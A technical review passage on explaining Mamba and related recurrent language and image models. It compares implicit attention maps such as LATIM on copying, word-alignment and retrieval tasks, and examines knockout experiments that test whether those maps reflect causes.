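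| Method | Mamba: AUC | Average precision | Recall at K | Mamba-2: AUC | Average precision | Recall at K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6-only map | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | – | – |
| LATIM, ℓ2 norm | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
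| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

LATIM's lead was large on Mamba-2 and small on the original Mamba. Average precision is more useful than AUC here because so few cells are correct. The three diagonals contain 148 of the 2,500 cells in the 50-by-50 block that links the copy to the source. A map that ranked 252 wrong cells above all the correct ones would still have an AUC of 0.89, but its average precision would be only 0.21.

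LATIM's lead on the original Mamba may come partly from how the methods handle negative values. An ℓ2 norm is never negative, whereas the S6-only map that Pitorro and Treviso plot for this model ranges from about −40 to 30. They do not mention taking absolute values before ranking the cells. If they didn't, a strong negative link to the right token would rank as the weakest. This might also be why MambaLRP did worse than chance here, although it won every masking comparison by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

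### The three-diagonal target

Pitorro and Treviso chose three diagonals as the target because both models' maps had a pattern slightly off the main diagonal, so the target came partly from the maps under test. They also chose which layer to examine after seeing where copying seemed to happen, which was layer 4 in Mamba and layer 3 in Mamba-2. Before training, they had given layer 4 of both models an attention-inspired initialisation that helps Mamba learn to recall, and this made an attention-like pattern more likely. They did not disable these layers to confirm the mechanism, and they do not report how accurately the models copied.

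Next-token prediction is an independent reason to expect the pattern to be off the diagonal. At the second copied letter, the model has to produce the third, so the content must come from the third source letter, one column to the right of the diagonal. The letters just before that source letter can help the model find the right place, but one isn't always enough, because the vocabulary has only 32 tokens and some must repeat in a string of 50.

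The three diagonals therefore mix the token that supplies the answer with tokens that only help to locate it. LATIM holds the layer's coefficients fixed, so it measures how much content a token supplies but not how the token helps the layer locate the answer. A map that perfectly identified the token that supplies each answer but ranked all other cells at random would have an AUC of about 0.67 and an average precision of about 0.41, both lower than the S6-only map's scores on Mamba-2.

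Maps with a broad band around the diagonal therefore score better against this target. LATIM includes the convolution, which spreads each token over several positions, and this may explain some of its advantage. But it could not have reached an average precision of 0.86 on Mamba-2 if many cells far from the diagonal had scored highly. LATIM clearly located the copying more precisely than the S6-only map did, though the test doesn't measure whether it divided credit correctly among neighbouring letters.

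### Matching words in translations

Translation has a similar known answer. In the pair "Es wäre gut, wenn wir diese Initiative unterstützen könnten" and "It would be helpful if we could support this initiative", a map should link "support" to "unterstützen". Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned models with 130 million and 370 million parameters to translate, then compared the models' maps with German–English sentence pairs whose words people had matched by hand.

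In its simplest form, the alignment error rate is

$$1-\frac{2\times\text{shared links}}{\text{links in the map}+\text{links in the reference}}.$$

If the map has 12 links, the reference has 10 and they share 6, the error is $1-12/22$, or about 0.45. Lower is better.

| Method | Source of the map | Mamba 130M | Mamba 370M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6-only map | Best layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
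| Mamba-Attribution | Best layer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| LATIM, ℓ2 norm | Best layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LATIM, ALTI | Best layer | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MambaLRP | Whole model | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | Whole model | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The "best layer" seems to be the one whose map had the lowest error, so Pitorro and Treviso needed the correct alignments to choose it. In the larger models, they could choose from 48 layers for each method. The S6-only map had the same advantage, so the choice of layer can't explain why its error was so much higher than LATIM's. But someone explaining a new translation would have no reference alignment for choosing a layer. Selecting the layer on one set of sentences and scoring it on another would give a more realistic result.

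MambaLRP produces a single map for the whole model, so it did not have this advantage, but it still came within 0.04 of LATIM's best layer. ALTI-Logit, the version of LATIM that also covers the whole model, did much worse. LATIM's vectors evidently contain a good alignment in at least one layer, but ALTI-Logit loses much of it when combining the layers.

Pitorro and Treviso repeated the test on translated talks in German and French, using reference alignments from an automatic tool. The ℓ2 version of LATIM had the lowest error in seven of the eight combinations of model and language, and the ALTI version had the lowest in the eighth. Errors for the ℓ2 version ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for the S6-only map. MambaLRP was no longer close, with errors of 0.65 to 0.68. It is hard to say why MambaLRP fell behind, because both the sentences and the way the references were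 made had changed.

Alignment is also a weaker test of faithfulness than copying is. A person links "could" to "könnten", but a model might also use "wäre" and "wenn", which show that the sentence is conditional. A faithful map would include those words, and each extra link would raise the error. Jacovi and Goldberg warned more generally that agreement with human labels mainly shows that an explanation is plausible.

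### The choice of baseline

LATIM adds the convolution, the gate, each token's content and the output projection to the S6-only map, and it takes the length of a vector instead of averaging weights over channels. Its lead in these tests could come from any of these changes.

The whole-layer map by Wolf and colleagues already includes the convolution and the gate, and it greatly improved on the S6-only map in image tests. Pitorro and Treviso neither test nor cite it. Their results show that LATIM improves on the simplest implicit attention map, but without this comparison they don't show how much of the improvement requires contribution vectors. Adding the whole-layer map to the copying and alignment tests would help measure that.

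LATIM's accuracy also depends on how it turns a vector into a number. Replacing the ℓ2 norm with ALTI lowered average precision in the copying test from 0.86 to 0.71 on Mamba-2 but raised it from 0.41 to 0.47 on the original Mamba. Both methods use the same contribution vectors, so a good decomposition does not by itself determine which tokens a heat map will highlight.

### Retrieving the wrong number

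Pitorro and Treviso also looked at tasks on which the models often fail. In passkey retrieval, the model reads a long text that contains one or more named numbers, then has to repeat one of them. Pretrained Mamba-2 models were right at least 99% of the time when a text of 1,024 tokens contained a single number. With several numbers, accuracy depended heavily on whether the correct one came first:

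| Numbers in the text | Position of the correct one | 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | First | 74.3% | 65.4% | 76.9% | 81.7% |
| Two | Second | 41.2% | 47.3% | 59.1% | 43.6% |
| Four | First | 46.9% | 53.6% | 82.0% | 64.4% |
| Four | Later | 22.2% | 26.7% | 53.4% | 31.8% |

For the 370M model, accuracy was 38% and 101% higher for the first number than for later ones. The paper calls these differences declines of 38% and 101%, but accuracy cannot decline by more than 100%. The actual declines were 28% and 50%.

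In one example, the text gives 4612365 for "determined-consignment" and later 5661907 for "itchy-obligation". When asked for the second number, the 370M model answered with the first. LATIM's ℓ2 map highlighted both numbers, which is consistent with the mistake but doesn't explain it, because a vector's length doesn't show which answer the vector supports. ALTI-Logit would have suited that question better because it measures the direct effect on a predicted token.

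The S6-only map highlighted "determined", "number for" and "mentioned", which Pitorro and Treviso call misleading. But "determined" is part of the name of the number that the model wrongly gave, so its weight could reflect the error. In their preprint, they also wrote that the S6-only map fails to capture the model's inconsistency. The published paper omits this sentence.

The accuracy figures are good evidence of the preference for the first number, and they don't rely on any map. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found a related pattern in a different recall task. When all the facts used the same relation, such as "likes", Mamba showed strong primacy and recency effects, recalling items near the beginning and end better. Pitorro and Treviso report that LATIM consistently highlights the first number, but don't measure how often this happens or whether it predicts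 wrong answers. Comparing the maps for correct and incorrect answers across the 1,000 test texts would show whether the maps can be used to detect the failure.

### Counting frequent words

Another task asks for the three most frequent words in a text of made-up words. In Pitorro and Treviso's example, the 370M model correctly named "fdcvcu" and "vgpnki" but gave "uqbcrh" as the third, which was only the fifth most frequent. When the model produced the first two words, LATIM's map put the most weight on the matching words in the text. For the third, the map did not highlight the correct word.

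They also found that the first few occurrences of a word had much higher scores than later ones. "Fdcvcu" appeared 68 times, and most occurrences received little weight. They suggest this may explain why the model can't count words accurately.

A model can still count occurrences when their scores fall. Suppose the first five occurrences each contribute 10 and the other 63 each contribute 2, all in the same direction. The total still rises with every occurrence, reaching 176. It would stop reflecting frequency if later contributions fell almost to zero or cancelled out, but vector lengths don't show cancellation. The layer's decay doesn't explain the falling scores, since decay by itself favours later occurrences. Removing early or late occurrences and rerunning the model would show which ones affect its answer.

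### How Mamba links a key to its value

These tests compare maps with an expected pattern, but they don't establish how the model does the task. Koren and colleagues looked in trained models for a recall mechanism they had already worked out. In this mechanism, the convolution shifts each key forward by one token so that it joins its value. A model that has read "B 3" can then answer 3 when B appears again as a query.

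After the convolution, each position contains two tokens, the current one and the one before it. When the query matches the stored key B, the layer therefore retrieves both B and its value, 3. The output projection keeps the value and discards the key.

The state works like a compressed table of keys and values. A full table for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens would have more than a million cells, but a model with D = 64 and N = 16 stores the values in 1,024 numbers. Although these numbers look random, Koren and colleagues could see the stored pairs after projecting the state back onto the vocabulary. They compare the state to a hash table, which uses a compressed form of each key to find its value.

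Accuracy stayed at 100% when decay, the gate or the activation was removed, and even when the convolution covered only two positions. With a convolution of one position, which cannot mix neighbouring tokens, accuracy fell to 6%, the rate expected from guessing among the 16 values in the text. The model could still identify which values had appeared, but not which key each belonged to.

### Comparing the trained map with the theory

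Koren and colleagues plotted the implicit attention matrices of trained models of several sizes beside that of the ideal mechanism, which puts weight only on tokens that follow a match for the query. They judged the matrices to be closely similar but did not calculate a similarity score. The matrices can still be meaningfully compared across models, because rotating a model's internal vectors can completely change its individual parameters without changing its output or its matrix.

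The trained matrices are noisier than the ideal because the model compresses its keys. If two unrelated keys are random unit vectors with N components, their inner product is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ in size, or 0.25 for N = 16. The resulting stray weights are part of the computation and add small amounts of the wrong values to the output.

Koren and colleagues used this noise, together with the noise from compressing the values, to predict how often recall succeeds. For a single query after $N_f$ pairs, with a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability is approximately

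$$p\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f+N}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, V = 1,024 and D = 64, the formula predicts 97% accuracy for N = 16 and 44% for N = 4. The accuracy of trained linear models closely followed the predicted curve. This is stronger evidence than the visual match, because the theory also predicts when the mechanism fails.

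In a variation of the task, Koren and colleagues paired the same key with several values and asked for the latest one. A single linear layer did about as well as guessing among those values. It failed because the ideal matrix gives the same weight to every value stored under the key. Two-layer models could solve the task by having the second layer write the difference between the new value and the old one.

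The theory covers only the simplified linear model. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but only after Koren and colleagues halved one constant to fit the data. They also tested pretrained Mamba-2 models on lists of random names and numbers, and accuracy fell as the lists grew, as it did in the passkey test. This drop does not show that the large models use the same mechanism.

### What each map shows for a known mechanism

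Because the ideal mechanism is fully specified, we can calculate what each method would show for it. When the query is B, the credit for the pair "B 3" is:

| Map | Credit to the key, B | Credit to the value, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S6-only map | 0 | 1 |
| Whole-layer map, averaged over channels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LATIM | 0 | 1 |

The whole-layer map gives B half the credit because half of the inner channels contain the previous token. But the output projection discards those channels, so B's content never reaches the output. LATIM includes the output projection and correctly gives B no credit for content. B is important as the key, but none of the three maps measures that role, and the whole-layer map's credit for B comes from the discarded content.

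This could mislead a comparison based on the copying target. If a model copied strings by this mechanism, the S6-only map and LATIM would each mark one diagonal, while the whole-layer map would mark two. With all other cells in random order, average precision would be about 0.41 for each of the first two maps and 0.72 for the whole-layer map, even though the extra diagonal would come from content that the model discards.

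## Cutting connections to test whether the maps describe causes

In the recall mechanism that Koren and colleagues worked out, the key B determines which value the layer retrieves, but none of the maps shows this influence. Every implicit attention matrix leaves out this kind of influence because it treats the weights that the layer computed from the tokens as fixed. Researchers have studied how much this omission matters by cutting or altering connections inside a model while it runs.

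### The part of a token's effect that the map omits

For one channel, the output at token $i$ is $y_i=\sum_k\alpha_{ik}x_k$. If a small change in $x_j$ also changes the weights, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\alpha_{ij}+\sum_{k\le i}\frac{\partial\alpha_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\,x_k .$$

The map contains only the first term, and the sum covers all of the token's effects through the coefficients. In Mamba, a token's write coefficient changes its own weight, and its decay coefficient multiplies the weight of every token before it. When $j=i$, the read coefficient changes the whole row. The coefficients depend on all of a token's channels, so a change in one channel can alter the weights in every other channel.

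In the three-token example, the last row of the matrix is $(0.8,\,3.2,\,-2)$ and the input is $(3,1,2)$. Suppose removing the second token also raises $A_2$ from 0.5 to 0.9, because an empty position erases less of the state.

| | From the first token | From the second | From the third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 2.4 | 3.2 | −4 | 1.6 |
| Second token removed, coefficients frozen | 2.4 | 0 | −4 | −1.6 |
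| Second token removed, $A_2=0.9$ | 4.32 | 0 | −4 | 0.32 |

The frozen map predicts an output with the wrong sign. Removing the second token lets more of the first token's content survive, which offsets 1.92 of the lost 3.2. The derivative has the same two terms. If $A_2$ falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.5 as $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, and no other coefficient changes, then $\partial y_3/\partial x_2=3.2-1.92=1.28$. The map's weight of 3.2 is 2.5 times the token's actual effect.

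Softmax attention also has a second term. If $z_{ij}$ is the score between a query and a key before the softmax, raising it changes the output at the rate $\partial y_i/\partial z_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}(v_j-y_i)$. This increases the source token's weight and reduces the weights of all the others, whereas in Mamba a token's decay reduces only the weights of the tokens before it.

An explanation method can include the second term by comparing two runs of the model. For each step of a Gated DeltaNet layer, Liang and colleagues split the change in the retained state into two parts. One is the change in the old state times the decay, and the other is the old state times the change in the decay. In the example, if the comparison run removes the second token, this rule gives that token 3.2 for its content and −1.92 for its decay, which add up to the correct 1.28. However, the result depends on the comparison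 run, since a different replacement for the token would give a different decay.

### Blocking attention in transformers

Attention knockout blocks chosen connections while a model runs and measures how the prediction changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how transformers complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and "is owned by" specifies the relation.

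Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They concluded that the last token first collects the relation, then uses it to extract the answer from the subject's position.

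To block a link, they set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow to sum to one again. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first token changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Mamba doesn't normalise its weights this way, so setting the 3.2 in the example to zero leaves the other weights unchanged at 0.8 and −2, and the output becomes −1.6.

The frozen map predicted the same result for removing the second token. The two must match, because the knockout removes the token's content from one output but leaves its decay unchanged. A knockout can therefore test whether the final prediction depends on the content passed along a link, but not whether the frozen-coefficient assumption holds in the layer where the link is cut.

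### Why one link is hard to cut in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to cut single links in Mamba-2.8B by calculating one token's exact contribution to another token's recurrence output and subtracting it. The model could often still refer to the blocked token in copying and factual recall.

This is because the convolution before the recurrence covers four positions, so the three positions after a token also contain some of its content. If the convolution left 40% of the content at the token's own position and spread the rest over the next three, the subtraction would miss 60%. Removing the rest requires dividing the activation's output among the tokens, which can be done in more than one way. Even with the whole-layer map's division, that content would influence the coefficients of the next three tokens.

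Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's vector just before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This blocks the token's content from reaching any later token through that layer. It also replaces the coefficients the layer would have computed from the token, so it tests content and coefficients together.

They applied this to 700 facts, one window of ten layers at a time. Blocking the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject also lowered it, both in the early layers, where the model presumably combines the parts of a name, and around layers 43 to 48 of 64.

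A different experiment provides evidence for the later stage. Sharma and colleagues ran the model on prompts with the subject swapped, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, and inserted internal vectors from the run with the original subject. Inserting the recurrence's output strongly affected the answer only in later layers at the last token. But because the averaging method blocks a token from all later positions, they could not make strong claims about what the last token itself receives.

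### Cutting links to the last token

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual links by setting entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero. They used 672 facts that every model in the main comparison completed correctly. The models were Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion, and Falcon-Mamba, a Mamba-1 model with 7 billion. In each window of nine consecutive layers, they cut all links from a group of tokens to the last token.

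| Links cut to the last token | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers |
| From the relation | Drop in very early layers | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise |
| From the first token | Strong effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| From the last token itself | Little effect | Drop, then a sharp rise | Little effect |

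The patterns were broadly the same in smaller versions of these models. The smallest Mamba models were affected more, but a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of their layers, and smaller windows made their results more like those of the larger models. Testing each model on all the facts it got right, instead of only the shared 672, changed little. Three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models also depended on connections from the subject in the late-middle layers.

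The result for the subject is the best supported in these experiments. Sharma and colleagues found the later drop in layers 43 to 48, which lie at 67–75% of the model's depth, and Endy and colleagues place the critical region at roughly 70%. The two groups blocked information in different ways, so their agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

The leak through the convolution doesn't undermine this finding either. Endy and colleagues cut all of the subject's tokens at once, but the convolution still carries some of the subject's content into the next three positions. If each word of "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the convolution at "by" reaches back to "Music", and this content survives the cut. Such leaks should usually make a link look less important than it is, so a large drop is credible, but a missing effect is harder to interpret.

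Sharma and colleagues found that Mamba needs information from the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers, whereas Endy and colleagues found that it needs links from the relation to the last token only in later layers. Both findings can be right, because information from relation words such as "owned" may pass first to neighbouring tokens, in the early layers, and then to the last token. Replacing a token's vector with an average disrupts both stages, but cutting links to the last token disrupts only the second.

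Endy and colleagues showed that links in the matrix carry content the model needs. They did not compare the size of the entries with the effect of cutting them, so their results do not show whether the links with the largest weights matter most, as a heat map implies. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) makes that comparison for a different mechanism, in which each layer of a model uses softmax weights to choose among the outputs of earlier layers. These weights are exact and directly visible, as in an implicit attention matrix, but the sources with the largest average weight did not have the largest causal effect. One group of sources with appreciable weight had no detectable effect.

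### Dependence on the first token

GPT-2 and nearly all the other transformers relied heavily on the first token, especially in the final layers, but the Mamba models did not. Endy and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, which earlier research had found to be more evident when attention is normalised. A softmax head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful, and the first token often receives the surplus. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), sinks also let a transformer adjust the output of individual heads and bias some of them towards nearby words. The same study found that design changes can suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

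Part of the contrast may come from the knockout method. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.05 to each of two others, blocking the first token raises the others to 0.5 each, ten times their original weight. The prediction can then change a great deal even if the first token contributed nothing useful. In Mamba, the same cut leaves the other weights unchanged. Setting the transformer's weight to zero after the softmax would also keep the other weights fixed, making the comparison fairer.

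Mamba also has something that resembles a sink. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that some units produce especially large step sizes at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. They suppressed the units that did so only at the opening marker. The loss on the first eight tokens after the marker rose by 2.13 nats more than when they suppressed random units in Mamba-1 2.8B, and by 1.84 nats more in Mamba-2 2.7B. (A rise of one nat means that the probability of the right token is typically about 2.7 times lower.) In texts of 1,024 tokens, both models retrieved a hidden item in all 30 trials before the units were suppressed and in none afterwards.

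Suppressing the same number of random units didn't harm retrieval, but in Mamba-1 suppressing other highly active units also destroyed it. Only the Mamba-2 result therefore points to units that respond specifically to the opening marker. These experiments don't contradict Endy and colleagues, because suppressing a unit removes what it does for every token, whereas their knockout removes only the first token's direct contribution to the last one. The experiments do rule out the broader conclusion that Mamba has no important mechanism for handling the start of a text.

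### Slowly decaying channels

Endy and colleagues also cut the links from the subject in only some channels. They ranked channels by the learned part of the decay and compared the slowest third with the fastest third. Cutting the links in the slowest third had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, and cutting them in the fastest third had little or no effect.

This is expected from the unrolled matrix, because a fast-decaying channel retains almost nothing of the subject by the last token, so cutting its link removes almost nothing. The experiment confirms that very small entries have little effect on the model's prediction, but it gives less evidence about the ranking of the larger ones.

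The slow and fast channels gave similar patterns for the relation, the first token and the last token. The ranking is only approximate because it leaves out the step size. A channel with a fast learned decay can still preserve its content if the tokens after the subject have step sizes near zero. Endy and colleagues describe the link between slow decay and a channel's role as correlational.

### When cutting a link raises the right answer's probability

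The strangest result came from cutting the last token's link to itself. Doing this in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The probability also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba. By cutting the link in one layer at a time, Endy and colleagues traced the rise in Mamba-1 to the last layer. They leave the explanation to future work.

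The link's name is slightly misleading. The convolution puts content from the last four tokens into the last position, so the cut also removes some of the relation's content. That doesn't explain why removing information would make the model almost certain of the answer.

The choice of facts may explain this result. The test used only prompts that the model already completed correctly, so anything that makes the model more confident in its first choice will raise the probability of the right answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one has a logit 0.5 higher than the other, which gives it a probability of 62%. Multiplying both logits by ten raises this to 99.3% without adding any knowledge of the fact.

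The cut could have this effect because Mamba normalises the last token's vector before computing the logits. If the last layer normally adds a large component mostly unrelated to the answer, removing that component makes the normalisation enlarge the rest of the vector. The last layer might also have learned to spread probability over several plausible continuations, which would help with ordinary text. Both explanations could be tested by making the same cut on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the probability of its wrong answer also rose to nearly 1, the link would affect the model's confidence rather than its access to facts.

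Either way, the size of a change in probability does not measure how much relevant information a link carried. A knockout also changes the scale of a layer's output and puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effects hard to attribute, but argue that because the effects are concentrated in particular layers, they suggest specific information is missing. That argument is persuasive for the subject, where the effect appears in every model and matches the result of a different method. It is weaker for the final layers of Mamba-1, where a localised effect went in the opposite direction. Cutting links of similar size from irrelevant tokens would be a useful control.

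They also note that the method treats nine layers and all of a layer's channels as one block, so it could miss a more scattered pattern, and that it does not show what information a link carries. Another limit they list is that it leaves out gating and convolution. They describe both as acting on each token independently, which is true of the gate, but the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens.

### Changing the coefficients directly

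The most direct evidence on frozen coefficients comes from experiments that change a token's coefficients but leave its link in place. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up, followed by a phonebook. Half of the prompts had the word "target" before the right entry. On long phonebooks, this word more than doubled one model's accuracy.

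Yarden and colleagues then ran the model on the prompt without the flag, but gave the ten digits of the right number their step sizes from the flagged prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the flagged prompt. The reverse exchange lowered accuracy to the level of the unflagged prompt. Multiplying the digits' step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100%, and shrinking them could bring it close to zero.

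A map with frozen coefficients would miss this effect of the flag, because it would include only the content that "target" contributed. If we removed the word but kept the matrix, the digits would keep their large weights, and we would predict that the model still finds the number. But removing the word changes the digits' step sizes, and the model often fails. A new map for the unflagged prompt might well show the difference, because a smaller step size directly lowers a digit's weight.

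Jiang and Zhang found a much smaller role for step sizes in the Mamba-2 units they studied. Removing or replacing their input-dependent part changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats for suppressing the units' output. Yarden and colleagues altered the tokens that contained the answer, across all layers, while Jiang and Zhang altered a small set of units chosen for their response to the start of a text. The error from freezing coefficients therefore probably varies between tokens, even within one model.

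### RWKV, delta-rule layers and hybrids

Nobody seems to have tried single-link knockouts on RWKV or on models made only of delta-rule layers. *RWKV* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, used a related method called causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's words with noise and measures which internal states restore the answer. RWKV-430M retrieved the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 4, just after reading "The Eiffel". This is one example, and it shows where the information is but not which links carry it.

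For delta-rule layers, the closest evidence comes from hybrid models, in which researchers have altered whole groups of layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for one value. They removed the outputs of three consecutive Gated DeltaNet layers just before the attention layer that looks up the answer. That attention layer's weight on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated.

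When they instead inserted the output of those three layers from a prompt about a different key, the model answered that prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying only the recurrent state had the same effect. From the removal test alone, the layers would have seemed unimportant. Kadem and Zheng warn about this redundancy problem, which could also hide an effect of Mamba's first token.

These layers matter mainly because they determine the attention layer's query. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the attention, taking either the query or the keys from a run without the three layers. With the changed query, attention selected the right entry in only about half of the prompts, while changing the keys made almost no difference. An explanation that froze the attention weights would miss most of this contribution, for the same reason that a frozen map misses a token's effect on decay.

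*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which combines attention with Mamba. After the model had read a context, they kept either its recurrent state or the keys and values that attention stored, then asked a question. With the recurrent state alone, the models could not retrieve a single value from a dictionary, but they still followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 70–80% as well as the complete model. With the attention memory alone, the models usually retrieved the value but almost never used the requested language.

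Deleting one memory leaves the model in an unusual state, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the models answered with the value from the first context in the language of the second. This fits the finding that recurrent layers help form the query, because the models processed the question after the swap and could still use their recurrent layers to do so. The route from subject to answer found in pure Mamba models may therefore not exist in a hybrid, where attention can retrieve the fact and the recurrent layers influence its query.

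## Image and video models that scan in several directions

Unlike the tokens of a text, the patches of an image have no single order. A recurrent layer that reads an image row by row from the top left can't pass information from the bottom of the picture to the top. Designers of image models therefore run the recurrence in several orders and add up the results. Vision Mamba reads the patches row by row, forwards and backwards. VMamba, another image model from 2024, scans in four directions, along the rows, along the columns, and in the reverse of each. VideoMamba reads a whole clip frame by frame, forwards and backwards.

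### One matrix for several scans

Let $x$ list one channel's values in ordinary reading order, and let $P_k$ be the matrix that rearranges them into the order of scan $k$. The recurrence multiplies the rearranged values by its own lower-triangular matrix $\alpha^{(k)}$, and $P_k^\top$ returns the outputs to their places in the image. Adding the scans gives

$$y=\Big(\sum_k P_k^\top\,\alpha^{(k)}P_k\Big)x .$$

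Ali and colleagues describe the attention map for a model with two directions simply as the sum of the two matrices. But the matrices first have to be rearranged into the same patch order, because otherwise the same row and column would stand for different patches in each.

Take an image of four patches, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them. Suppose that every write and read coefficient is 1 and that the state halves at each step. The row scan reads a, b, c, d, and the column scan reads a, c, b, d. Patch c is two steps after a in the row scan and one step after it in the column scan, so it receives $0.25+0.5=0.75$ from a. The reversed scans reach c before a and add nothing. Patch d is three steps after a in both forward scans, so it receives $0.125+0.125=0.25$. With the patches in the order a, b, c, d, the whole matrix is

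$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0.75&0.75&0.25\\0.75&4&1&0.75\\0.75&1&4&0.75\\0.25&0.75&0.75&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every patch now receives input from every other patch, so the matrix is no longer triangular. It also has a pattern unrelated to the content of the picture. Patches b and c touch only at a corner, as do a and d, but the weight between b and c is four times the weight between a and d. This is because b and c are next to each other in all four scans, while a and d are always at opposite ends.

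In a real model the decays depend on the input, which can strengthen or weaken this pattern. Vision Mamba has no column scans, so its pattern is more lopsided. Its standard grid is 14 patches wide, so the patch directly below a given patch is 14 steps away in the scan. If the state keeps 90% of its content at each step, 90% of a patch's contribution reaches the next patch in its row, but only 23% reaches the patch directly below.

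Extending this to a map of the whole layer depends on where the convolution takes place. VideoMamba has a separate convolution for each direction, which mixes each token with those before it in that scan, so the convolution matrix goes inside the sum, next to $\alpha^{(k)}$. VMamba applies one convolution to the two-dimensional image before any scanning, so the convolution matrix goes outside the sum, on the right.

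### Where the classifier reads

Vision Mamba places its classification token in the middle of the sequence, after 98 of the 196 patches. The forward scan brings the token the top half of the image, and the backward scan brings it the bottom half. The nearest patches in the sequence are at the right end of the seventh row and the left end of the eighth, not at the centre of the picture. If each step again keeps 90% of the content, a patch 14 steps away reaches the token with 23% of its content, and the top left patch with about 0.003%. Patches near the token therefore tend to dominate the map, whatever the picture shows. If the token came first, the forward scan would bring it no patch content, and the backward scan would favour the top row.

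Stacked layers weaken this effect, because a distant patch can pass its content to a nearer one in one layer and from there to the token in another. The token's position also affects the model itself. When Yang and colleagues tested a small Mamba-2 image classifier, a classification token in the middle gave 77.2% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the average over all patches. When they spread 12 extra tokens evenly through the sequence, the central ones gave the clearest feature maps. A band of high weights around the token may therefore correctly show what the model relies on. It could also raise the map's score in tests against object outlines, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

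### Scores from control theory

Many image models with four scans average the outputs of all patches instead of using a classification token. In *X-VMAMBA*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) propose explaining such models without attention matrices, because in their view these models have none. They use controllability, which in control theory describes how well an input can steer a system's state.

Their first score measured how strongly each patch affects the state at the end of each scan. The resulting heat maps were bright in the corners where scans begin and end. In the four-patch example, the same score is 2.25 for a and d and 1.5 for b and c. Mabrok and Zafari recognised this as an artefact of the method. They replaced the score with one that adds up a patch's effects on all outputs of a scan:

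$$s_j=\sum_{i\ge j}\Big\|C_i\Big(\prod_k A_k\Big)B_j\Big\| .$$

Apart from a difference in step numbering, each term is the absolute value of an entry in the implicit attention matrix, with the coefficients held fixed. The score is therefore the sum of the absolute values in one column of that matrix, although the paper says no such matrix exists. In the four-patch example, the score is 5.75 for a and d and 6.5 for b and c before averaging over the scans, so position still affects it, but less than before and in the opposite direction.

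The paper's printed algorithm differs slightly from its formula because it adds the signed effects on later outputs before taking the absolute value. A patch with weights of 0.9 and −0.9 in two later outputs gets 1.8 from those outputs under the formula and zero under the algorithm.

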